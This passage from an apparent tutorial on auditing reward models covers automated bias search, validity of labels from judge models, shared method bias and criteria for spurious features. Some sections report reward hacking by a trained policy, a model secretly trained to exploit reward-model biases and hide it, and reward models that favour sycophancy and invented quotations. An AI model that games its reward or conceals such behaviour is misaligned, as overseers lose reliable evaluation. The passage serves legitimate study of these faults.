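In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) searched for features that raise a response's score from a reward model but lower its rating from a strong language model. They studied Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge.

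The researchers wrote a list of 20 topics, such as Python debugging and opinions on politicians, and generated prompts for each. Six open language models answered the prompts. Another language model then read groups of responses in order of reward and proposed features. The researchers merged similar features, leaving 64 per topic.

In each round of the search, GPT-5-mini adds the candidate features to responses, and the reward model and Claude both compare the rewritten responses with the originals. The algorithm keeps the candidates that best combine a large rise in reward with a low win rate in Claude's comparisons, and a language model writes four variations of each. After five rounds, up to ten candidates per topic are tested on held-out prompts, with rewriters from three companies and a Bonferroni correction. The correction doesn't need to account for the hundreds of candidates discarded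 earlier, because the held-out prompts weren't used to discard them.

A manual check left 17 features, from 7 of the 20 topics. The researchers tested these again on unseen prompts. They doubled the median of the three rewriters' p-values, so that a feature had to hold for at least two rewriters, and set the threshold at 1 per cent after correction. For ten features, both the reward model's preference and Claude's dislike were significant. The other seven failed this test, although they had already passed one corrected test on held-out data. Some of them may still be real, because the final test was stricter.

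The search found the reward model's liking for extra spaces while working on political questions. This is how the idea developed:

| Round | Candidate feature | Mean change in reward | Claude's preference for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

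The first idea came from a typo in a single response. None of the sampled responses on this topic had triple spaces, so reading them more carefully would not have revealed the reward model's preference for triple spaces. The first two candidates lowered the reward, and a search that kept only successful candidates would have dropped them. Wang and colleagues found the same preference on more than half, but not all, of the conversational topics that call for plain text.

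Another search, on questions about invented events, found that the reward model gave higher scores to responses containing a brief, unsourced quotation from a named official. One edited response says it can't verify a change to the game *Elden Ring*, then quotes the developer denying the change. The researchers suspected that the reward model favoured false details more broadly, and they wrote a new feature to describe this before seeing the test results. Adding invented details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, while Claude preferred the altered responses only 16 per cent of the time. A feature found by such a search may therefore be a special case of a broader one, and reading the edited pairs is the best way to notice this.

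Wang and colleagues also compared searches of one, three and five rounds, each with 320 candidates in total. Five rounds gave the best results and one round the worst, but they ran each version only once.

### Scoring every one-token response

When responses are very short, we can score every possible one instead of relying on proposals. In exhaustive token search, we give the reward model a prompt that asks for a one-word answer, score every token in its vocabulary as the response, and sort the tokens by score. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each prompt requires about 128,000 scores.

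Researchers who ran this search with prompts about values found large differences between reward models trained for similar purposes, and systematic differences between high-scoring and low-scoring tokens. The scores changed with the framing of the question, much as people's judgements do, and the models overvalued common tokens. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) combines the same search with controlled training of reward models to trace such preferences to the language models that the reward models were built from.

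For a given prompt, this search can't miss a high-scoring token. But there are already about 16 billion possible two-token responses, and a one-token response can't contain a bulleted list, a worked solution or a false quotation. The search also produces a ranking of tokens, not a feature. If "freedom" and "love" rank highest, somebody still has to propose what they have in common and test that idea on ordinary responses.

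### Measuring what a search misses

We can estimate how much a search misses by planting biases and counting how many it finds. Wang and colleagues changed an ordinary reward model's score whenever a response began with a word like "Sure" or contained headers or a list. They also added random noise to represent everything else that affects the reward. The first step of their search often proposed the right feature even when the noise was much larger than the planted effect. It did best when the feature was neither rare nor nearly universal in the sampled responses.

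The experiment had only ten trials per condition, so its measured success rates are imprecise. Even if a search finds a planted bias in all ten trials, its true success rate could be as low as 74 per cent, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. The experiment also tested only the proposing step, and only with features that are easy to put into words. Planting a bias through training would be more realistic and need not be difficult. Other researchers have given a reward model a strong preference for certain formats by biasing less than 1 per cent of its training data.

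Researchers can also use existing annotations to test a search for unlisted features. In a dataset of online comments, Ravuru and Srivastava knew of eight identity groups whose mention might be linked to the label "toxic". Their search recovered six without using the annotations, but missed "male" and "female". Ranking single words by their association with the label recovered none of the eight.

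A full audit can be tested in the same way. In an exercise at Anthropic, four teams investigated a language model that researchers had secretly trained to exploit biases of reward models and to hide this. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a version for others to practise on. This version tests whether auditors can find such biases through a policy's behaviour rather than by searching the reward model itself.

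When nobody knows the right answers, we can compare independent searches. Suppose one search finds 12 features, another finds 10, and they have 6 in common. The second search found half of what the first did, so its 10 features are perhaps half of the total, which would be 20. In general, the estimate is

N ≈ n₁n₂ / n₁₂,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers found by each search and n₁₂ is the number found by both. Together the searches found 16, so about four remain. Ecologists use this method to count animals. It assumes that a feature found by one search is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. Two language models trained on similar text will tend to think of the same features, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small. Counting the overlap also requires deciding whether "extra spacing" and "triple spaces" are one feature or two.

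A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that there is nothing to find. Suppose a search detects 60 per cent of planted biases, and we initially thought it as likely as not that the reward model had a bias of that kind. After an unsuccessful search, the probability is still

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 0.29,

assuming no false positives. Wang and colleagues found nothing in 13 of their 20 topics and say that they have probably not exhausted the possibilities, though they think it unlikely that they missed anything obvious and widespread. The search for latents in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* likewise did not find all the features relevant to the reward.

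The responses in the sample matter as much as the number of candidates. Most searches start with responses from existing language models, but a policy may come to write quite differently during reinforcement learning. Repeating the search on responses from several stages of training would cover more of what the policy learns to write. Developers who report that a search found nothing should also report what share of planted biases it detected, how strong those biases were and how often they appeared in the responses.

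## Why labels from one instrument cannot confirm themselves

Held-out pairs usually get their labels from the same instrument as the training pairs. If that instrument is a language-model judge that favours longer responses whatever their quality, every check that relies on the judge will count the same bias in a reward model as a success. To detect the bias, we need labels from an instrument that doesn't share it.

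Psychologists worked out the logic of such checks in the 1950s. They wanted to measure qualities like anxiety and intelligence, which nobody can observe directly, and they could compare their tests only with other imperfect measures.

### Convergent and discriminant validity

The simplest way to validate a test is to correlate it with a criterion, a measure that everyone accepts as correct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) deals with qualities that have no such criterion. In one example, a psychologist records how often patients count the dots in a drawing, as a sign of "compulsive rigidity", and compares this with psychiatrists' ratings of the same trait. A psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign of rigidity as straightening blotters,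 so it is arbitrary to treat the rating as the standard for judging the test.

When we have no criterion to check a measure against, we have to look at a pattern of evidence. A test of anxiety should correlate with other signs of anxiety, such as sweating under the threat of failing an exam. It should hardly correlate with social class or career plans, since a strong correlation would suggest that it measures ambition. Preference labels need to be checked in the same way, because an annotator's verdict on helpfulness is only another measure of helpfulness and may be a poor one.

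*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) turned this idea into a procedure. Measures have convergent validity if different methods of measuring one construct agree, and discriminant validity if measures of different constructs correlate only weakly, even when they share a method. Testing for both requires at least two constructs and two methods, and produces a table of correlations called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

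In this invented example, people and a judge model rate the same responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations we get when the same raters repeat the same ratings.

| | People, helpful | People, harmless | Judge, helpful | Judge, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, helpful | (0.75) | | | |
| People, harmless | 0.25 | (0.80) | | |
| Judge, helpful | 0.50 | 0.15 | (0.92) | |
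| Judge, harmless | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.70 | (0.90) |

People and the judge agree moderately on helpfulness (0.50) and on harmlessness (0.45), which is evidence of convergent validity. Both figures are also higher than the correlations between different constructs rated by different methods (0.15 and 0.20), a requirement that many published tests fail, according to Campbell and Fiske.

The judge's helpfulness ratings correlate at 0.70 with its own harmlessness ratings, which is higher than their correlation with people's helpfulness ratings. When the judge rates one construct and people rate the other, the correlation is only 0.15 to 0.20, so most of the 0.70 probably comes from the judge's method. The judge may, for example, rate fluent responses highly on both constructs. People's ratings of the two constructs correlate at 0.25, which suggests a much smaller method effect.

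A developer who had only the judge's ratings would see two very reliable measures and might conclude that harmless responses are usually helpful. (Campbell and Fiske also ask that the constructs relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods we use, but checking this takes at least three constructs.)

Real matrices can be much worse. In one that Campbell and Fiske reprint, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy, honesty, poise and drive, and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. Peer ratings of different traits correlated at 0.63 to 0.78, while the two measures of the same trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16. The children had evidently formed a general impression of each classmate and rated every trait by it. ArmoRM's safety head, which often scores the more helpful response higher, may have a similar problem.

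Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists test construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures remains unknown.

### A label in three parts

To see how a shared method misleads a validation, write each label as

L = T + M + e.

T is the construct, M is the method part (the instrument's biases, such as a bias toward length), and e is noise that changes from one labelling to the next. Suppose the three are independent and each has variance 1. One reward model has learned T + M, and another has learned T alone. We want the second because it measures only the construct.

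A correlation is a covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances. The first model has variance 2, the label has variance 3, and they share T and M, so their covariance is 2. The first model's correlation with held-out labels is therefore 2/√6, or 0.82. The correlation for the model that learned only T is 1/√3, or 0.58, so the first model looks much better even though it is worse.

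Now a second instrument labels the same responses. Its labels are T + M′ + e′, where M′ is its own method part and e′ is its own noise. The first model shares only T with these labels, so its correlation drops to 1/√6, or 0.41. The other model's correlation stays at 0.58, so it now ranks above the first.

But if the two method parts correlate at 0.5, perhaps because both instruments score long responses somewhat higher, the first model's covariance with the new labels is 1.5 and its correlation is 0.61. The first model again ranks ahead, so the second instrument does not reveal the fault.

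| What the model learned | Labels from the same instrument | Second instrument, independent method part | Second instrument, method parts correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T + M | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| T | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

If all the quantities follow normal distributions, a correlation of c between model and labels means that they rank a share 1/2 + arcsin(c)/π of pairs the same way. This share is the held-out accuracy. The model with the habit scores 80 per cent on labels from its own instrument, 63 per cent on labels from the independent instrument and 71 per cent on labels from the overlapping one. The model without the habit scores 70 per cent on all three.

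More training data won't solve this. The noise is unpredictable, so the best prediction of the labels from the response is T + M. A reward model that fits its labels as well as possible has therefore learned all of the habit, M.

The method parts here hide the fault once their correlation exceeds √2 − 1, or about 0.41. When their variance is larger, a lower correlation is enough, such as 0.31 if both have variance 4.

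We can also detect a method part in the labels before training anything. If one instrument labels the responses twice, the two sets correlate at 2/3, because they share T and M. Labels from two instruments with independent method parts correlate at only 1/3. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability and validity as regions of one continuum, where reliability is agreement between very similar methods and validity is agreement between very different ones. A judge that always repeats its own verdicts is reliable, but we can't tell from this consistency how much of each verdict is M.

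Real labels are more complicated. Longer responses are often better, so T and M may correlate, and a judge may favour length for some questions but not others.

### Choosing a second instrument

A second instrument is useful to the extent that its habits differ from those of the first. Common choices differ a great deal in this respect:

| Second instrument | What it probably shares with a judge model | What it may reveal |
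|---|---|---|
| The same judge with another prompt | All the preferences it learned in training | Effects of the wording and criteria |
| Another model of the same family | Much of the developer's training data and guidelines | Quirks of one version |
| Another developer's model | Web text, and perhaps a taste for polished prose | One developer's preferences |
| Human annotators | The instructions, and some liking for length | Preferences peculiar to language models |
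| A program that checks answers | Little, apart from errors in the answer key | Any preference unrelated to correctness |

Changing the prompt is easy and can show how much a model's labels depend on it. Pita (2026), in *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?*, reviews studies in which language models read texts and record, or "code", whether a construct is present. When researchers asked GPT-4 separately about each of several moral themes, it found only about 15 of every 100 comments that people had marked as concerning authority. When others listed all the themes at once, it marked far too many comments as concerning authority, and only 13 to 19 per cent of those matched the human labels. The same changes hardly affected its coding of care, another theme. The authority labels therefore partly reflected how the question was asked. Even labels that stay the same across prompts may reflect tendencies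 that the model has under every prompt.

In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained language models that search for documents before answering, and wanted the models' reasoning to be faithful to what they found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled 27,000 samples of such reasoning. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter reward model on 24,000 of them, and it matched Claude's labels on 89.9 per cent of the rest. To reduce circularity when evaluating existing search models, they used a later model from the same family, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the judge.

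The reward model and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed 88 per cent of the time on one search model's outputs, but only 73 per cent of the time on those of a version trained with an extra reward for correct formatting. The reward model called 33.9 per cent of that version's reasoning faithful, while Claude called 24.1 per cent faithful.

Comparing two judges' labels could not reveal a fault in the question both were given. The paper defines faithful reasoning as a valid summary of, or deduction from, the retrieved documents, but the judges are asked only whether the reasoning "considers" them. Reasoning that considers a document but misreads it would meet that standard, and two judges who answer the question correctly will agree that it does.

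One of the researchers then labelled 100 samples by hand. The reward model agreed with these labels on 91 samples, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.819 (kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement). The 95 per cent interval for the agreement rate runs from about 84 to 95 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had supplied the training labels, agreed with the researcher on 85 samples, for a kappa of 0.699.

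The T + M + e example leads us to expect that the reward model would do better than its teacher. In that example, a model that learned T + M correlates at 0.41 with an independent second instrument, while the labels it learned from correlate at only 0.33, because the model has lost the teacher's noise (e) but kept its habits (M). The reward model's higher kappa is therefore no evidence that it is free of Claude's habits.

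Zhou and colleagues also report using this reward model for all later training and evaluation. The average faithfulness score rose from 0.608 to 0.697 after reinforcement learning, but the same model seems to have produced both the scores and the training reward.

A program that compared final answers with the correct ones provided a separate check. Accuracy rose from 0.431 to 0.447, so the training did not harm correctness, which is a different property from faithfulness. The check was more informative for a run that used the faithfulness reward from the first step, where faithfulness reached 0.766 but accuracy was only 0.433. The researchers concluded that the policy had learned to hack the reward.

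### Shared habits

Developers often add more judges in the hope that their errors will cancel. Noise does cancel in an average, but shared habits remain. If the method parts of n judges each have variance 1 and correlate with one another at ρ, the method part of their average has variance

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

If the judges' method errors correlate at ρ = 0.5, averaging more judges never reduces the method variance below half that of a single judge. A panel of 174 such judges reduces it about as much as two judges whose method errors are independent.

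*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) studies how to combine many verdicts into one probability. Li compared verdicts from 174 reward models on RewardBench 2 and concluded that any one model adds little information to the other 173. Li attributes this to the models sharing a few related training recipes, with the same base models and preference data.

This is an interpretation, since the study did not measure how similar the recipes were. The combined error was also already 0.006, close to the lowest value Li's method can reach (about 0.005), so adding another judge from any source could hardly have reduced it.

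Another of Li's results is evidence against treating models from the same family as copies. On the benchmark JudgeBench, a panel of 38 judges from nine families had an error of 0.0157, compared with 0.0185 for a panel of only the best judge from each family, so the other 29 judges evidently helped. Part of the gain may come from averaging out noise, which would leave shared biases in place. Li could also adjust for the judges' biases using correct answers to half of the questions, which a developer who has only the judges' verdicts can't do.

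To measure how much of a result comes from the instrument, we have to change the instrument and keep everything else fixed. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) did this for studies that ask language models about their own preferences. The models answered questions about 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or losing their memory between conversations. Each question came in five formats, including forced choices and requests for an exchange rate between outcomes, with five repetitions of each.

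Only 12.4 per cent of the variance that distinguished the models was common to all formats. The other 87.6 per cent depended on the combination of model, format and outcome. In simulated data with no format effect, that second share was below 36.5 per cent in 95 per cent of cases.

Hung also computed how well a model's ranking of the outcomes would carry over to other formats, on a scale from 0 to 1. A ranking averaged over the five formats scored 0.348, and a study would need about 38 formats to reach 0.80. By the same arithmetic, a ranking from a single format would score about 0.10.

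These figures don't transfer to preference labels. They come from a small research sprint project in which three of the eight models, including Claude, gave too few usable answers to stay in the main analysis. An exchange rate and a forced choice may also measure somewhat different constructs, in which case some of the disagreement is legitimate. But we could apply the same design to preference labels by having several instruments label the same responses from the same policies, then computing how much of the difference between the policies remains when the instrument changes.

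People and language models can also share habits. Pita describes a study in which ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and judged how attracted the daters were to each other. ChatGPT's judgments correlated with the raters' at 0.21 to 0.35, but both correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the daters had actually exchanged contact details. Both took negative words as a sign of rejection, although in these transcripts such words weakly predicted attraction. Someone who validated ChatGPT against the raters would have counted this shared mistake as evidence of accuracy.

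Even very different measures may agree because of something other than the construct. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, finds that the common factor extracted from many benchmarks often reflects model size rather than any particular capability. Preference labels could have the same problem. If the better response in most pairs comes from a larger model, two instruments may agree because both detect the larger model's writing.

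### Partial independence

One objection is that independent instruments don't exist. Language models learn from human writing and preferences, and people also reward length. If every instrument has the same faults, comparing them seems pointless.

The two instruments don't have to be fully independent, however. In the T + M + e example, the second instrument ranks the two models correctly as long as the correlation between the method parts is below 0.41. It can also be enough for the second instrument to be independent in the respect being tested. NaiveVerbosityModel, a baseline that scores responses only by length, did well on Chatbot Arena votes but not on answers that a program had verified. A developer who suspects length bias should therefore test for it with the program-verified answers, even though the program doesn't measure most of what makes a response helpful.

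Rating a second construct can help when the instruments' habits overlap. Suppose two instruments rate helpfulness and harmlessness, the constructs are independent, and each instrument brings the same habit to both ratings. If the method parts of the two instruments' ratings correlate at 0.5, their helpfulness ratings correlate at 0.50. One instrument's helpfulness ratings also correlate at 0.17 with the other's harmlessness ratings, which only the shared habits can explain. Subtracting 0.17 from 0.50 leaves 0.33, the correlation we would get if the instruments' habits were independent.

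Campbell and Fiske make the same point about their matrix. Overlapping methods raise all the correlations between methods, so we should look at how much higher those correlations are for the same construct than for different constructs. They call this relative validity and think it may be all we can hope for in practice.

The subtraction corrects only for habits that affect ratings of both constructs. If both instruments mistakenly lower helpfulness ratings for hedging but don't change harmlessness ratings, their helpfulness ratings will agree too much, and the correlation between constructs won't show it. And if helpful responses really do tend to be harmless, part of the 0.17 comes from that relationship, and we subtract too much.

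Cronbach and Meehl answer the objection with the history of the thermometer, which became the better instrument even though it was first checked against a poor criterion, people's sense of hot and cold. At first people had only that sense, and they came to trust the mercury column because it roughly agreed with it. They later found that observers agreed better about the column than about how things felt, that samples of one material melted at nearly the same reading, and that a theory of heat could explain why mercury expands.

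Similarly, a reward model first trusted because it agreed with hurried annotators might turn out to predict something they overlooked, such as whether users' code runs a week later. But the thermometer gained its authority from new kinds of evidence, and further agreement with people's sense of warmth would not have been enough.

### When instruments disagree

Suppose a reward model does well on labels from a judge and badly on labels from people. The model may have learned the judge's habits, the human labels may be careless, or people and the judge may understand helpfulness differently. Cronbach and Meehl wrote that when two tests of one construct fail to correlate, "there is no way to know" whether either test or the construct is at fault.

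Random error also causes some of the disagreement between instruments. If each label is the true value plus an independent random error, and true values and errors have equal variance, two instruments with no systematic biases would correlate at only 0.50. We therefore need to know how consistent each instrument's repeated labels are before we interpret its disagreement with another instrument.

Zhou and colleagues ran into such a disagreement when they measured whether a model's final answer followed from its reasoning. One instrument searched the reasoning for the words of the answer. The other was a language model trained to decide whether one text implies another. This is the share of answers that each found faithful for two search models, on a collection of short factual questions:

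| Search model | Word search | Implication model |
|---|---|---|
| SearchR1-7B-PPO | 80.8% | 58.3% |
| DeSA-3B | 45.2% | 72.6% |

The two instruments rank the search models in opposite orders. The researchers read some of the cases, found that the implication model often rejected good answers because they were short, and adopted the word search. Those rejections explain why the implication model is stricter in the first row, but not why the word search is stricter in the second. The word search may be stricter there because DeSA-3B's reasoning paraphrased its answers.

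Adding a third instrument does not necessarily show which one is wrong. If two judges agree with each other and people disagree with both, the human labels may be poor, or the judges may share a bias. Taking a majority vote assumes the first explanation. Looking at what the disputed cases have in common is more informative. If people and the judges disagree mainly when the longer response is worse on the facts, we can check the facts. We can also make edits with a known effect. Changing 84 °C to 100 °C introduces an error into the Mont Blanc response, so an instrument that prefers the edited version is at fault, however many others agree with it.

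Reading the disputed cases may instead show that the construct was vague. For example, "helpfulness" is vague until someone decides whether it includes politeness. Pita recommends splitting a construct into components in advance, having the language model quote the text that supports each one, and combining the results by a stated rule. We can then see on which component the instruments' labels differ. But if one model assesses all the components, its biases can affect all of them.

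### Models inside the audit

The tests in the earlier sections also rely on language models, often at several steps:

| Step | Example | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling features | GPT-4-turbo in *SEAL* | The labeller and the reward model both mistake a cautious tone for harmlessness |
| Rewriting responses | GPT-4o in *RATE* | The effect exists only in GPT-4o's kind of prose |
| Checking edits | GPT-5-mini scoring its own edits in *RewardExplainer* | Changes that the model makes without being able to recognise them |
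| Naming latent features | GPT-4o in *SAFER* | A plausible name for a latent that responds to something else |
| Judging stated reasons | Gemini-3-Pro in *R-Align* | Good reasons that Gemini would not have given |
| Deciding what is a bias | Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* | Any bias that Claude shares, because the search keeps only features that Claude dislikes |

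The risk is greatest when one model performs two steps, the second of which is meant to catch errors in the first. Suppose a model rewrites 100 responses and makes an off-target change in 30 of them. A separate checker that catches 80 per cent of these bad edits and accepts all the clean ones will accept 6 bad edits, which is 8 per cent of the edits it accepts. If the rewriter checks its own work and catches only 20 per cent, it will accept 24 bad edits, or 26 per cent of the edits it accepts. Self-checking also accepts more edits overall, so it may look more successful.

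The reward model may also have learned from the same language model's labels. If GPT-4o supplied the labels, made the edits and checked them, a preference for its own polished style could raise the score of every edited response. An auditor would then attribute the increase to the feature the edits were meant to add. Using different model families for the separate steps reduces this risk, especially if people decide which way each edit should move the verdict, as in Chen and colleagues' study.

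Human labels are expensive, but we can collect them for the pairs where they are most useful. In the T + M + e example, the two reward models rank only a quarter of the pairs differently, and labels on the other pairs don't help us decide which model is better. Where the rankings differ, labels from an independent instrument agree with the better model 62 per cent of the time. About 125 human labels on these pairs would usually be enough to detect this advantage, compared with about 500 on pairs chosen at random.

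A sample of disputed pairs can't show how accurate either model is overall, and it contains no pairs on which both make the same mistake. Developers should therefore also have people label some randomly chosen pairs, including ones on which the models agree.

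## When reliance on a feature is a fault

Suppose a counterfactual test shows that a reward model scores responses 0.5 higher when they contain a bulleted list. This alone doesn't make the model wrong, because lists may also make those responses better. The argument for calling it an error needs two premises:

1. Adding the feature raises the score by a certain amount.
2. Adding it does not raise the quality of the response by a corresponding amount.

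The tests in the earlier sections support the first premise. The second premise needs a judgement about quality, which we can't get from scores, gradients or latent features. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy used Claude for that judgement when they searched for biases, and Chen and colleagues used human annotators.

### Length, hedging and refusal

A feature can be part of quality, a sign of it or a distraction. Adding a feature that is part of quality makes the response better. A mere sign tends to occur in better responses, but adding it alone improves nothing. Which of these a feature is depends on the prompt:

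| Feature | Part of quality | Sign of quality | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | The user wants a 500-word story | The user asks why Rome fell, and longer answers tend to cover more causes | The user asks for the capital of Italy |
| Hedging | The user asks about a drug on which the trials disagree | The user asks for an ancient date, and writers who hedge tend to have checked it | The user asks for 7 × 8 |
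| Refusal | The user wants help poisoning a neighbour | The user mentions an overdose, and responses that decline to discuss doses tend to say where to get help | The user asks how to kill a frozen computer program |

Relying on a sign of quality can be reasonable. A reward model that can't check an ancient date may rank existing answers better by favouring the hedged ones. But if we train a policy on its scores, the policy can learn to hedge without getting the date right, and hedging then stops being a useful sign of a better answer.

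The right effect of a feature depends on the prompt, so its average effect can't show whether a reward model treats it correctly. If a model rewards refusal on harmful prompts and penalises it on harmless ones, the average effect of refusal can be zero, the same as for a model that ignores refusal.

### A stated specification

One standard is a written specification of what should count toward the score. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) told annotators that refusing a harmful request is generally better than complying with it. By that rule, a reward model that scores compliance higher is usually at fault. The rule doesn't cover harmless requests, and "generally" allows exceptions. But anyone can apply it, and developers can't quietly change it after seeing the results.

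However, people value qualities they can't put into words, so a reward model may be right to reward something the specification omits. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much a specification leaves out. They collected 2.8 million texts from seven fields, including mathematics, journalism and fiction, with records of which ones people upvoted, accepted or gave prizes to. They then predicted these outcomes from explicit criteria, which a program or a language model could apply, and compared the results with the predictions of a language model trained on both the criteria and the texts.

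For stories on a Reddit writing forum, the explicit criteria reached an AUC of 0.665, and the researchers estimate that further criteria would raise it only to 0.668. The model trained on the texts reached 0.79, or about 0.73 after the researchers corrected for spurious features. When the two methods disagreed about which academic papers were highly cited, the text-trained model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria.

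Spangher and colleagues claim only that several other explanations for the gap fail, not that they have proved it consists of tacit knowledge. Upvotes and citations are also imperfect measures of quality, and an undiscovered shortcut would widen the gap too. A feature missing from the specification may therefore be legitimate, but the developer needs some other evidence that it is.

### Human preferences on the same pairs

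Bharadwaj and colleagues used people's choices as the standard. They tested five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). For each feature, they took 100 questions and used RATE's double rewriting to make a pair of responses to each, one with more of the feature than the other. The sycophancy questions contained opinions, such as that modern art is lazy, and the vagueness questions were about language technology. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference.

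The study reports how often a model prefers the version with more of the feature (skew) and how often its choice differs from the human preference (miscalibration). Across all five features, the models disagreed with people 39.4 per cent of the time. The reward models disagreed with people more than 50 per cent of the time on jargon and vagueness, but only about 15 per cent of the time on lists.

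The reward models preferred lists much more often than they preferred verbosity (89.5 against 60.1 per cent), but people preferred lists about as often as the models did. Judged against people's preferences, the models' strong reliance on lists was a smaller fault than their weaker reliance on other features. The language-model judges did worse on sycophancy, choosing the sycophantic version roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

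A reward model and the human majority can favour lists at the same rate and still disagree about individual pairs. If each favoured lists 90 per cent of the time, independently of the other, they would disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent of pairs. The observed 15 per cent is only slightly lower, so the reward models may not favour lists in the same pairs as people do.

The researchers also trained the reward models on new pairs in which the response with the added feature always lost. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points on vagueness and 17.1 on jargon. But it rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent on lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent on sycophancy, because the reward models had not preferred these features more than people did before this training. With 100 pairs per feature, these small rises could be partly chance, but we would expect disagreement to rise when training corrects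 for a bias the models didn't have. Repairs like He and colleagues' retraining against padding and similar behaviours carry the same risk.

The most serious problem with this standard is that people can be wrong too. If half of them choose flattery, a reward model that chooses it half the time has the right skew by this standard, although a developer may want it to reward flattery less. Similar habits among annotators may have caused the bias. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two responses had a list, annotators chose it 65.5 per cent of the time. If the people used for comparison share that habit, a reward model's agreement with them would count as evidence that it has no fault.

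The miscalibration formula can also treat indifference as a preference. Most participants could declare a tie, but the formula counts any pair without a majority for the edited version as a preference for the other version. A reward model that slightly prefers the edited version is then counted as wrong even if people see no difference.

### A causal criterion

In statistics, a spurious correlation is usually one that isn't causal. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which are related because both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide wouldn't brighten the night, but brightness could still help predict the tide. Under the causal criterion, a reward model may rely on a feature only to the extent that changing the feature changes the quality of the response.

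Spangher and colleagues needed a criterion of this kind to keep shortcuts out of their text-trained model. They define a spurious feature as one that predicts the labels without capturing the construct, and look for such features in three steps:

1. Channel tests look for information from outside the text, such as the time of day when someone posted it. One such test scrambles the words and checks whether the model can still predict the outcome.
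2. Path tests check whether a feature predicts the labels only through its correlation with something else. Horror prompts might attract both first-person stories and upvotes, for example, so the researchers compare stories within a genre.
3. A language model judges whether the feature reflects how the item was collected, selected or presented, rather than the quality of the work.

The procedure detected all the artificial shortcuts planted to test it, such as a footnote mark added to 55 per cent of successful jokes and 15 per cent of unsuccessful ones.

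Natural features are harder to assess because statistics alone can't show whether they are spurious. The first two steps might show that first-person stories get more upvotes within every genre, but they wouldn't show whether writing in the first person makes a story better. That requires a judgement, which a language model makes in this procedure. To find out whether a feature causes quality, we have to measure quality with and without it, so the causal criterion still needs a specification or human judgement.

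As in regression, controlling for the wrong variable can also hide a real benefit. For example, controlling for length can hide the better explanation that a longer text allows. Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling for length, topic or genre changes what their model predicts, since it then predicts choices among texts that are similar in length, topic or genre.

Combining the standards is therefore better than choosing one. Under the causal criterion, we compare versions of a response with and without the feature. People can then judge each pair against a specification, written in advance, of what counts as an improvement for each kind of prompt, while a program or an expert checks the facts.

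### From the score to the policy

Developers care about faults in a reward model mainly because of what the policy will learn from it. For the objective in the first section, expected reward minus a penalty of weight λ for drift, the best policy has a known formula:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/λ).

Each response becomes more or less likely according to its reward. If λ is large, so that optimisation is mild, e^(r/λ) is roughly 1 + r/λ. Write φ for the amount of some feature in a response, such as its length. The average amount of that feature in the policy's responses to a prompt then changes by about

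Cov(φ, r)/λ,

where the covariance is over the original policy's responses to that prompt. A feature therefore spreads if it tends to occur in the policy's higher-scoring responses, whatever the reason for their higher scores. A counterfactual test measures only what the feature itself contributes to the score.

### A clean audit and a biased selection

Hahm and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model they trained to write two kinds of response to prompts containing "can you". The good responses repeatedly mentioned "AI", and the responses that didn't mention it were unhelpful or harmful. The researchers then had four independent reward models select the best of up to sixteen responses.

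First they tested the reward models on 1,000 controlled pairs. GPT-4.1-mini wrote two similar responses to each prompt, and only one of them used the keyword. All four reward models usually preferred the response without it. But when they scored the trained policy's own responses, those with the keyword scored higher on average:

| Reward model | Controlled pairs won by the keyword response | Effect of keyword on mean reward, controlled pairs | Difference in mean reward, policy's responses |
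|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 24.2% | −4.5 | +31.1 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.03 | +0.09 |
| URM | 12.9% | −1.6 | +6.5 |
| QRM | 30.3% | −0.4 | +1.0 |

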